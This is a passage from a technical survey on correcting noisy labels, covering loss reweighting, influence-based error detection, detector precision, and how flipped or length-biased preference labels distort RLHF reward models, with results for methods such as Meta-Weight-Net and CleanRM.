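1. Take a trial step on a noisy batch, using the current weighting function.
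2. Measure the loss on trusted examples after the trial step, and adjust the weighting function to lower it.
3. Return to the starting point and take the real step with the adjusted weights.

The adjustment uses the same inner product as before. When an example's gradient agrees with the trusted gradient, the function gives more weight to losses of that size. Many examples have similar losses, so the function pools evidence from all of them. In a test by Shu and colleagues, its weights stabilized during training, while those from the earlier rule kept fluctuating.

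The method also learns the shape of the function, so the developer doesn't have to choose it. With 40% uniform noise, it learned to give smaller weights to examples with larger losses, which are more likely to be mislabelled. When the labels were clean but some classes had very few examples, it learned to give larger weights to examples with larger losses, because these tended to come from the rare classes. On Clothing1M, the collection of product photographs with real label errors, the weight rose with the loss at first and then fell, which favours moderately difficult images over both easy ones and those with very large losses.

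Because the weight depends only on the loss, a correct label on an unusual example and a wrong label on an ordinary one get the same weight if their losses are equal. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, a reward model soon learns to predict that preference. The wrong labels then have small losses, so no function of the loss can separate them from correct labels.

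### Comparisons with loss correction

Shu and colleagues tested both reweighting methods and Gold Loss Correction with 1,000 trusted images. The figures show the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs. Flip noise here changes labels to one of two other classes.

| Data and noise | No correction | Ren and colleagues' rule | Gold Loss Correction | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
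| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 68.1 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 70.8 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 51.1 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 43.0 | 51.0 | 62.2 | 58.6 |

Meta-Weight-Net did best with uniform noise, and Gold Loss Correction did best when 40% of the labels had flipped. Gold Loss Correction probably did better there because its transition matrix lets it learn from images with flipped labels, whereas reweighting can at best ignore them.

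The matrix used in forward correction has less of an advantage on real label errors. On Clothing1M, Meta-Weight-Net reached 73.7% with 7,000 verified images, about four points more than forward correction. This fits the expectation that reweighting works better when errors vary between examples, though the result comes from only one dataset.

Hendrycks and colleagues obtained much worse results for reweighting when they tested Ren and colleagues' rule against their own method. The figures below are areas under the error curve, so lower is better.

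| Data and noise | Trusted share | No correction | Ren and colleagues' rule | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 5% | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 5% | 53.3 | 21.9 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 5% | 48.8 | 68.5 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 25% | 45.4 | 72.8 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 5% | 62.1 | 67.2 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100, flip | 25% | 59.6 | 71.5 | 24.7 |

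Reweighting did worse than no correction in all six CIFAR-100 settings, with a mean error of 70.0 against 54.4. This contradicts the gains that Ren and colleagues and Shu and colleagues found on the same images. The tests used different networks, and Hendrycks and colleagues' averages include clean data, where reweighting does harm. But reweighting also got worse as the trusted share grew, and with 25% trusted, training on those images alone gave an error of 52.2. More verified data should not hurt, so a problem with tuning or implementation seems more likely than a basic flaw in the method. Gold Loss Correction's advantage over reweighting is less doubtful, because it also did better in all eight noisy settings that Shu and colleagues tried.

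Some of the apparent benefit of reweighting does not come from the trusted labels. Ren and colleagues included a control that weighted images randomly, and it reached 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label noise, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training and 86.9% for their reweighting rule. They suggest that random weights discourage the network from memorising individual labels. Uniform noise is therefore a poor test of whether the trusted set helps.

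A harder test moved 40% of the labels to a single "background" class. On CIFAR-10, random weights reached only 69.5%, while the rule reached 86.7% with ten trusted images per class. A much simpler method came close, reaching 85.2% by stopping ordinary training early and then continuing on the same trusted images. On CIFAR-100, the rule reached 59.3% and the simpler method reached 55.2%.

Reweighting can also lower accuracy when few labels are wrong. With clean CIFAR-100 labels, Shu and colleagues measured 80.0% accuracy for ordinary training, 73.0% for Ren and colleagues' rule and 78.8% for Meta-Weight-Net. Discarding good examples may explain part of the drop, but not necessarily all of it, since Gold Loss Correction discards nothing and also fell to 73.8%.

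### How the filter wears out

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed how such weights change over the course of training. In their version, each weight starts at one half, carries over from one step to the next and moves up or down with the inner product, within the limits of 0 and 1. They prove that training goes through three phases:

1. Alignment: the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1, and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. This takes 1 + 1/(mαηγ) steps, where m is the number of trusted examples, η the learning rate, α the step size for the weights and γ a measure of how clearly the model separates the classes.
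2. Filtering: the weights stay at these extremes, and the model learns from the correct labels alone until its error on the trusted examples is close to zero.
3. Post-filtering: the guarantee ends, and mislabelled examples can regain weight.

The filter fails because it depends on the model making mistakes on the trusted examples, which it eventually stops doing. With the squared loss used in the proof, an example's gradient is its residual (the prediction minus the label) multiplied by the gradient of the prediction. The inner product v·gᵢ therefore contains the trusted residuals as a factor. If they shrink from 1 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the product shrinks a hundredfold. Approximation errors in the calculation do not shrink with it, so they eventually determine which way the weights move.

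The proof assumes a very wide, fully connected network, two classes, a small learning rate and a step size for the weights that is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Its most restrictive assumption is that the inner product of the prediction gradients is above γ for any two examples of the same class and below −γ for any two of different classes, although a weaker version allows all these values to be shifted by a constant. The original form excludes cases like comparison C, because it requires every noisy example to be clearly similar or clearly opposed to every trusted one. Comparisons of answers on unrelated subjects are unlikely to meet that condition.

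In a small experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights went through all three phases, although the final drift was slight. Meta-Weight-Net, which works somewhat differently, deteriorated much more. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, its accuracy peaked at 85.6% during training and ended at 74.5%. Ren and colleagues, in contrast, found that their rule kept its accuracy until training stopped. Stopping early helps here too, but the developer needs verified examples from outside the trusted set to choose when to stop, because the loss on the trusted set keeps falling.

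Zhang and colleagues propose a score that takes less compute and avoids the fading signal. It compares the network's internal representation of a noisy example with those of the trusted examples and checks whether similar examples have the same label, without using the trusted loss. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels changed to a related class, the method reached 73.2% accuracy, against 53.4% for Meta-Weight-Net at its best point.

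### Influence scores

Reweighting never has to decide whether a label is wrong. Detection does: a method scores every label, the developer chooses a threshold, and the labels beyond it are dropped, changed or sent to a person. Many scores come from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from statistics into modern machine learning. With g as the gradient of the training example and v as the gradient of the examples of interest, such as the trusted set, their formula gives

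drop in loss per unit of extra weight ≈ v · H⁻¹g.

This is the product from the reweighting rule with one addition, the inverse of the Hessian H. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how the other parameters readjust once training is complete. Suppose H in the earlier example has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The scores for A, B and C then change from 0.8, −0.6 and 0 to 0.47, −0.57 and −0.33. Comparison C now appears harmful, because a change in the tone parameter would shift the accuracy parameter in the wrong direction. H requires a great deal of computation for a large network, so practical methods approximate it.

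*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) leaves out H. Its score, TracIn, sums the products v·g at several training checkpoints, each multiplied by the learning rate. TracIn is nearly the same quantity that Ren and colleagues calculate for each batch, but it is used to rank examples after training rather than to weight them during it.

Both teams also tested a version that needs no trusted set, called self-influence, which measures a training example's influence on itself instead of on trusted examples. With TracIn, this score is the sum of the example's squared gradient lengths. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains why this finds errors: unlike a correct label, a wrong one usually gets no support from other examples, so the model has to learn it from that example alone. Garima and colleagues changed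 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the most plausible wrong class. The top fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, compared with fewer than half for the rival methods. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking emails in order of self-influence uncovered the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss.

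Self-influence measures how unusual a label is, not whether it is wrong. When *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* applied it to the original handwritten digits, many of the highest-scoring images were distorted or ambiguous. Self-influence should also miss errors that follow a consistent pattern. If thousands of annotators prefer flattering answers, their labels are consistent with one another, so none of them looks unusual.

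Trusted examples can expose such a pattern, because the model will get some of them wrong and a developer can trace the mistakes to the labels responsible. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) does this with a small, correctly labelled validation set. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) similarly traces misclassified test images of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Most of the flipped digit labels had scores marking them as harmful, and flipped X-ray labels also tended to score higher than the rest.

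### Precision and the error rate

What a developer should do with flagged labels depends on precision, the share of them that are actually wrong. Let p be the share of all labels that are wrong, d the share of wrong labels that the detector flags, and f the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)].

A detector that catches 80% of wrong labels and flags 10% of correct ones has a precision of 73% if a quarter of the labels are wrong, but only 7.5% if 1% are wrong. The table applies these rates to 100,000 comparisons.

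| | 25% of labels wrong | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels flagged | 20,000 | 800 |
| Correct labels flagged | 7,500 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 73% | 7.5% |
| Error rate after dropping all flagged labels | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Error rate after reversing all flagged labels | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| Flagged labels a person checks per error found | 1.4 | 13 |

Reversing every flagged label helps only if precision is above 50%, since reversing a wrong label removes an error and reversing a correct one adds an error. With 1% of labels wrong, it would multiply the number of errors by ten. Dropping the flagged labels is safer, but in that case it removes 9,900 correct comparisons along with 800 wrong ones. Many of the correct ones will be unusual examples that the model most needs. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) evaluates detectors by the model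 trained on the filtered data, because two detectors with equal error rates can remove very different examples.

A detector with low precision is best used to choose labels for manual review. When 1% of labels are wrong, finding one error takes an average of 100 random checks, but only 13 checks of flagged labels, even though most flags are false. When 25% are wrong, the detector helps less, reducing the average from 4 checks to 1.4.

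Precision varies widely in practice. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known datasets for natural label errors and had five people review each flagged example they checked. On average, 51% of the flagged labels they checked were wrong. In QuickDraw, a collection of sketches with an estimated error rate of 10%, 1,870 of 2,500 were wrong, compared with only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, which had an estimated error rate of about 0.5%. But precision can be high even when errors are rare. In a set of newsgroup posts with an error rate of about 1%, 82 of 93 flagged labels were wrong.

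Tests with artificial errors may overstate how well error-detection methods work. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several of these methods on real mistakes that annotators made when drawing boxes around objects in images. A method based on the training loss found at most 41.5% of the errors, and its precision was often below 20%. All the methods performed worse than earlier tests with artificial errors had suggested.

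A detector can correctly flag a label as wrong without identifying the right one. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can leave errors in place or introduce new ones. Of the 54 confirmed errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in CIFAR-10, reviewers agreed on the detector's suggested replacement in only 18, and in 32 they reached no majority. A comparison has only one alternative label, which makes repair easier when one answer is clearly better, but when reviewers cannot agree on which is better, the reversed label is also doubtful.

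## What wrong labels do to a reward model learned from comparisons

In comparison data, the pattern of wrong labels matters more than their number. Random flips weaken the reward signal, but the reward model usually still scores the better answer higher. Errors that favour one type of answer can make the model learn a wrong ranking. The noisy labels alone seldom show which kind of error a dataset contains.

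### Random flips

Let p be the probability that an uncorrupted judge prefers answer a to answer b, which is σ(r(a) − r(b)) under the Bradley–Terry model. With a uniform flip rate ε, answer a wins the recorded comparison if the judge chose a and the label survived, or if the judge chose b and the label flipped:

recorded preference for a = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If answer a is preferred with probability p = 0.80 and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, the recorded preference for a is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68, which is still a majority. In general, flipping multiplies the preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so any rate below 50% leaves the same answer in the majority. However, the score gap shrinks from log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, and finding out which answer is ahead takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 2.8 times as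 many here.

A reward model that ranks answers correctly is still useful when the gaps between its scores are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The paper proves that if the reward ranks every pair of answers correctly, this policy has a higher average true reward than the one it started from. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise treats correct ranking as the goal of reward modelling, rather than accurate preference probabilities.

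With limited data, random flips do reduce accuracy. Nishimori and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counts as better. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained language reward models on three public datasets, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 160,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

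| Training data | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary loss | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Digits, sigmoid loss | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

The digit networks trained on the same pairs a hundred times, so they had ample opportunity to memorise the flipped labels. The sigmoid loss helps because it limits how much any single comparison can contribute, but it recovers only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them. The drop on HH-RLHF may look small partly because its test labels also contain errors, which shrink the measured difference between a good and a bad reward model.

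Wrong labels also damage a reward model before its accuracy falls much. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped 10% of the HH-RLHF training labels, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. The average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair halved at a flip rate of about 16%, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had likewise found that accuracy held steady while predicted probabilities drifted towards one half. In Wu's experiment, scores also depended more on length as the evidence about quality weakened. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped.

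### Errors that favour long answers

Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 5% of those pairs. In the other 30%, the shorter answer is better, but annotators like length so much that they mislabel 60%. The overall flip rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%, close to the 20% that did little harm to the order in the earlier example. The table shows the preference for the longer answer before and after correction, assuming a careful judge would always choose the better answer.

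| | Longer answer better | Shorter answer better |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 100% | 0% |
| Recorded labels | 95% | 60% |
| Corrected with one rate of 21.5% | above 100% | 68% |
| Corrected with separate rates of 5% and 60% | 100% | 0% |

The third row shows the recorded preference after subtracting ε and dividing by 1 − 2ε, which is what the corrected loss does on average. As in the earlier example, where one rate was used for unlike pairs, this correction strengthens the wrong preference in the right-hand column. It overcorrects in the left-hand column because the single rate is too high there.

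The single rate fails because it leaves out the direction of the errors. A developer can keep the direction by always listing the longer answer first instead of shuffling. "The longer answer is better" and "the shorter answer is better" are then two classes, with flip rates of 5% and 60%. These rates add up to less than 1, so the loss correction for class-dependent noise works, as the last row shows. Estimating a rate for each comparison would not necessarily help. *When Human Preferences Flip* bases its estimates on features such as the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference in their lengths, which can be identical in both classes.

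An expert who audited 500 random comparisons would overturn about 18 of the 350 labels where the longer answer is better and about 90 of the 150 where the shorter answer is better. Even if sampling error lowered the measured error rate in the second group from 60% to 52%, the correction would still favour the shorter answer in those pairs. But the expert would see the pattern only if they thought to sort the errors by length. If flattery were the cause, they would need to split the same audit differently.

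Even a small bias in the labels shifts a reward model's scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose condition while working affects their choices. If this raises the probability that they prefer one of two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.53, a reward model that fits the labels will score that answer 0.12 higher than the other.

Wu reversed 30% of the HH-RLHF labels in three ways to test how much the placement of errors matters. Reversing labels on random pairs changed the smaller model's preferred answer in 20% of test pairs, and reversing them on the pairs with the widest score gaps changed it in 23%. Reversing them on the pairs with the narrowest gaps changed it in 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. This method produces more wrong labels than a judge who guesses on close pairs would, because it mislabels every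 close pair.

A reward model can learn a wrong ranking even when most labels for every pair are right. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, from best to worst. Judges easily see that B is better than C but miss much of what makes A good. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 88 times. When all pairs have the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by total wins, so B comes first with 128 wins to A's 120. A uniform flip rate cannot cause this reversal, because it pulls all the totals towards the average by the same proportion.

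### What noisy comparisons cannot reveal

Comparisons have the same ambiguity as the single ratings discussed earlier. If users' recorded preference for blunt answers falls from 0.80 to 0.68, they may like bluntness less, or a fifth of the labels may now be flipped. The same 0.68 also fits a true preference of 0.20 with 80% of labels flipped. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that this second ambiguity is general: reversing all the reward scores and treating reliable annotators as reliably wrong leaves the probability of the data unchanged. A policy trained on the reversed scores would pursue the opposite goal.

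With some assumptions, it is sometimes possible to estimate the flip rate from the comparisons alone. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, the recorded preference rate for the better answer never exceeds 1 − ε, however bad the other answer is. A rate that levels off at 90% on very unequal pairs therefore suggests that 10% of labels are flipped. This inference fails when the error rate varies between pairs.

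Xing describes such variation with a simple equation:

log-odds of the recorded choice = default + attention × true score gap.

The default is the judge's habits, such as choosing the first answer or the better-formatted one. Attention is how much of the real difference the judge notices. A 55–45 split has log-odds of 0.2, which could come from a true gap of 0.2 that judges notice fully (attention 1) or a gap of 4 that they almost entirely miss (attention 0.05). Xing calls the two cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as near ties, although the hidden difference could be a serious factual error in a fluent answer.

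Xing proves that if judges' defaults can take any value, any set of scores can explain any set of recorded preferences. If the defaults are fixed at zero, any scores that agree with the majority on each pair can explain them. Neither a bigger reward model nor more labels can determine which of these explanations is correct. Even when judges have no defaults and the only goal is to learn which answer is better, cutting their attention to a tenth raises the number of comparisons needed about a hundredfold.

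Methods that learn preferences and error rates together face the same difficulty. *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that its method recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that its flip rates converge if the preference model is already accurate. In CleanRM, Pan and colleagues use trusted labels to avoid this circular dependence, but their proof also assumes that good and bad answers both occur close to every example.

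### Removing length bias from AI judges

Length bias seems easier to remove, because anyone can measure length. A common approach is to add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, estimate it from the judge's verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the verdicts contain no information about the size of this term. Their model is

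log-odds of choosing a over b = q(a) − q(b) + c × (x(a) − x(b)) + position effect,

where q is quality, x measures length or elaboration, and c is the judge's bonus for it. Suppose a long answer (x = 1) leads a short one (x = 0) by 1. The long answer may be better by 1 with no bonus, equally good with a bonus of 1, or worse by 1 with a bonus of 2. Every verdict has the same probability in all three cases. On 48 sets of real verdicts, changing c and refitting the qualities made no difference to the fit, and it still made none with 26 times as many comparisons. The position effect is easier to estimate because the same pair can appear in both orders.

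The usual software still returns a value for c because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. It then counts any part of the judge's preference that correlates with length as bias. The results depend on whether that assumption is true. The table shows the share of the best items that each ranking recovered.

| Test | Link between length and quality | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
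| Constructed answers, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | None, by design | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| SummEval, summaries scored by people | Longer tends to be better | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, answers ranked by GPT-4 | Longer tends to rank higher | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The SummEval result, from 20 articles, is the more convincing evidence of harm, because the standard of quality on Nectar is itself an AI ranking that rewards detail, so the correction there may have removed some of GPT-4's own bias. By contrast, a correction fitted to verified human verdicts raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on an adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks attractive.

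Xu and colleagues suggest applying the correction only if it agrees with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials on 60 sets of answers. However, even with 40, it allowed only 59% of the useful ones.

They also tested a design that needs no verified verdicts. The judge compares two versions of the same answer, one terse and one with elaboration that adds no content. The quality terms cancel, so the bonus and the position effect can be estimated separately. In place of verified verdicts, the design relies on the writer's knowledge that the two versions are equally good, so it works only for features that someone can change without changing quality.

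### Error and disagreement

Calling a label wrong assumes that a right one exists. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer practical help to sympathy, 40% prefer sympathy, and nobody makes a mistake. A developer who treats the 40% as errors will correct the recorded preference for practical help from 0.6 to (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1, and the minority's view disappears from the reward. Now suppose that everyone prefers practical help but 40% of labels are random errors. The recorded preference is again 0.6, and in both cases two annotators agree 52% of the time. Asking the same annotators again distinguishes the two cases. Annotators with settled tastes repeat their choice every time, while those who make random errors repeat it only 52% of the time.

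*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines such repetitions in two public datasets with 100-point ratings. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, the same annotator's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for three pairs of equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. So at least some labels reflect neither a stable taste nor a stable judgement of quality.

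Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response: answers from people who have no opinion, opinions formed on the spot, failures of measurement such as careless reading, and genuine preferences. In 44 PRISM cases, an annotator had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. One had rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the cases to a lack of opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to failures of measurement and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. The classification relies on their reading of the content, but it shows why a single flip rate describes label errors poorly. There is no right label to restore when the annotator had no opinion, and an opinion formed on the spot may depend on the wording of the question.

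Asking an annotator the same question repeatedly won't reveal that they have misunderstood it. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will answer consistently, even if the developer meant "informative". Changing the instructions would help here, whereas a flip-rate correction would treat the annotator's honest answers as careless mistakes.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so this filtering may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves reward models.

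### Published noise rates

Estimates of the noise in preference datasets range from about 1% to nearly 50%, largely because they measure different things. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures in the first five rows, and *RLTHF* (2025) gives those in the next two. The figure in the last row is based on an agreement rate cited by Wu.

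| Dataset | Estimate | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39% | Labels flagged by Cleanlab, an error-detection program |
| SHP | 48% | Same |
| UltraFeedback | 6% | Same |
| HelpSteer | 4% | Same |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1% | Same |
| HH-RLHF | 25% | Pairs in which a model preferred the rejected answer |
| TL;DR | 20% | Same |
| HH-RLHF | 37% | Disagreements between researchers and annotators |

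None of these figures is a count of verified mistakes. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it can flag labels that reflect a minority preference and miss labels that reflect a bias the model has learned. The 39% figure is based on 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, which suggests that the program classified each answer separately as "chosen" or "rejected". A good answer can be rejected because the other was better, and that can't be predicted without seeing both. Much of the 39% may therefore be neither error nor disagreement about values.

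Model-based estimates have some practical support. *RLTHF* reports that policies trained on its flipped labels did better than policies trained on the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) improved a reward model's validation results by flipping the 20% of labels with the lowest preference strength, a score calculated from reward models. These gains suggest that many of the flipped labels were misleading. But flipping labels to match a model also makes the data more uniform. If most annotators favour longer responses, it can remove the few labels that went against that bias.

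Agreement rates are just as hard to interpret. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite a range of 60–70% from Anthropic and NVIDIA, and earlier estimates that 20–40% of public preference data is noisy. If researchers and annotators agree 63% of the time and the researchers are always right, the annotators' error rate is 37%. If both groups make independent errors at the same rate, that rate is about 24.5%, because 1 − 2 × 0.245 × 0.755 = 0.63. If the answers are close in quality or people want different things, the error rate could be zero. A developer therefore cannot take a value for ε from any of these figures.

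Even indisputable errors may go unnoticed until someone reads the data. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found by manual inspection months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

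## Tests of trusted-set methods on reward models

Most of the evidence for trusted-set methods comes from image classifiers, but Pan and colleagues tested such methods on reward models when they introduced CleanRM. They compared it with 20 other correction methods, eight of which also use trusted labels. CleanRM gives every example its own pair of flip rates, so in principle it can handle errors that vary from one answer to the next.

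### Two flip rates for every example

CleanRM works with single rated answers. A small neural network estimates the two flip rates of each one, μ for a good answer recorded as bad and ν for a bad answer recorded as good. The method then turns the recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into a recovered label:

recovered label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If 30% of good answers are recorded as bad (μ = 0.3) and 10% of bad answers are recorded as good (ν = 0.1), the correction changes a recorded "good" to 1.5 and a recorded "bad" to −0.17. Neither value is a possible label, but the corrected labels average to the true ones, which are 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The average for a good answer is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and the average for a bad answer is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

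The trusted examples are fresh, so CleanRM compares the noisy and trusted collections as wholes, using optimal transport. This technique measures how different two collections are by the least effort needed to move one onto the other, as if each were a pile of earth. The noisy examples in a batch share one pile equally, and the trusted examples share the other. Moving earth from noisy example i to trusted example j costs

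mismatch between recovered label i and trusted label j + squared distance between their embeddings.

A language model represents a text as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar texts have similar embeddings. The distance term discourages matching a noisy answer about a recipe to a trusted answer about tax just because their labels agree.

For each batch, the method finds the way to move the whole pile that takes the least total work, then adjusts the network to reduce that work. Once the estimates settle, it trains a reward model on the noisy set with the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues, using each example's own μ and ν. The trusted labels affect this reward model only through the flip rates, whereas Gold Loss Correction also trains on them directly.

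### What the proof assumes

The corrected loss is unbiased if the flip rates are exact and add up to less than 1 for every example. It is harder to tell whether the matching finds the right rates, because one comparison of shares can't determine both. For example, suppose that, among similar answers, 80% of the trusted labels are good but only 60% of the recorded labels are. Rates of μ = 0.25 and ν = 0 explain the difference, since 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8, but so do μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.2, since (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.8.

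Pan and colleagues get around this by assuming that the optimal plan matches each example only to very similar trusted ones, that these include both good and bad answers, and that the matching is correct for good and bad answers separately. In practice, though, a group of near-identical answers will often be all good or all bad. Trusted examples that cover one half of the range can then be used to estimate only one of the two rates there.

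The proof also replaces each recorded label with its average for a given correct label, but the algorithm has only individual labels. For an individual label, the formula gives 1 or more when the recorded label is "good" and 0 or less when it is "bad". If the mismatch is a squared difference, setting both rates to zero therefore minimizes the cost, whatever the trusted labels are. CleanRM rescales the costs within each batch, which may prevent this, but the proof doesn't cover that step. The experiments don't compare the estimated rates with the true rates, although these are known in a simulation, so the evidence for the estimator is how well the final reward models predict.

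### Results on three datasets

For the tests, Pan and colleagues converted one score from each of three datasets into a good-or-bad label: helpfulness (0 to 4) in HelpSteer, an overall score (1 to 10) in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm (0 to 3) in PKU-SafeRLHF. They kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set (at most about 1,850 labels for HelpSteer). They corrupted the rest by flipping each label with its own probability, which they set using the predictions of a reward model trained on the original labels.

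The table shows R² on test data with the original labels. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average label, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Method | Trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold Loss Correction (2018) | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| Meta-Weight-Net (2019) | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
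| SelectiveRM (2026) | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (2026) | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM (2026) | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Every method improved on uncorrected training, and CleanRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. It led TrainRef, the next best, by 0.052, 0.013 and 0.032. The results don't include the spread across repeated runs, so the 0.013 lead may not be reliable.

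The five trusted-set methods from 2018 to 2022 did surprisingly badly on HelpSteer, where nine of the 12 methods without trusted labels beat all of them. Pan and colleagues write that methods with trusted labels generally did better, but on this dataset the two groups have almost the same average, at 0.163 and 0.168. Verified labels evidently matter less than a method that suits the noise. Gold Loss Correction assumes that all good answers have the same flip rate, and Meta-Weight-Net weights each example only by its loss. Neither approach fits flip rates that vary with the content of the answer.

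CleanRM's ablation, a test that replaces one part of the method at a time, supports this explanation.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One global rate, unbiased loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate rates, unbiased loss | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

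CleanRM lost 46% of its gain on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF when it used one global rate. The global version also forces μ and ν to be equal, which could account for part of the loss but probably isn't the main cause, because Gold Loss Correction allows two different rates and scored about the same.

The unbiased loss beat forward correction here, but Patrini and colleagues found the reverse with images. CleanRM trains only a small network on top of a language model and stops early, which may leave less room to lower the loss by exploiting its negative weights. R² also depends on how accurate the predicted probabilities are, whereas the image tests measured only classification accuracy.

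The published errors imply that about 90% of HelpSteer's test labels belong to one class, so a model can score well by predicting that class almost every time. This explains why CleanRM did not have the lowest mean absolute error on any dataset. Its error on HelpSteer was 0.163, while always predicting the common class would give about 0.10. Mean absolute error favours overconfident predictions, so R² is the better measure.

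### How far the results can be trusted

The main comparison has no baseline trained on the trusted labels alone. Such a baseline could be strong here, because a small network on top of a good language model may not need many labels.

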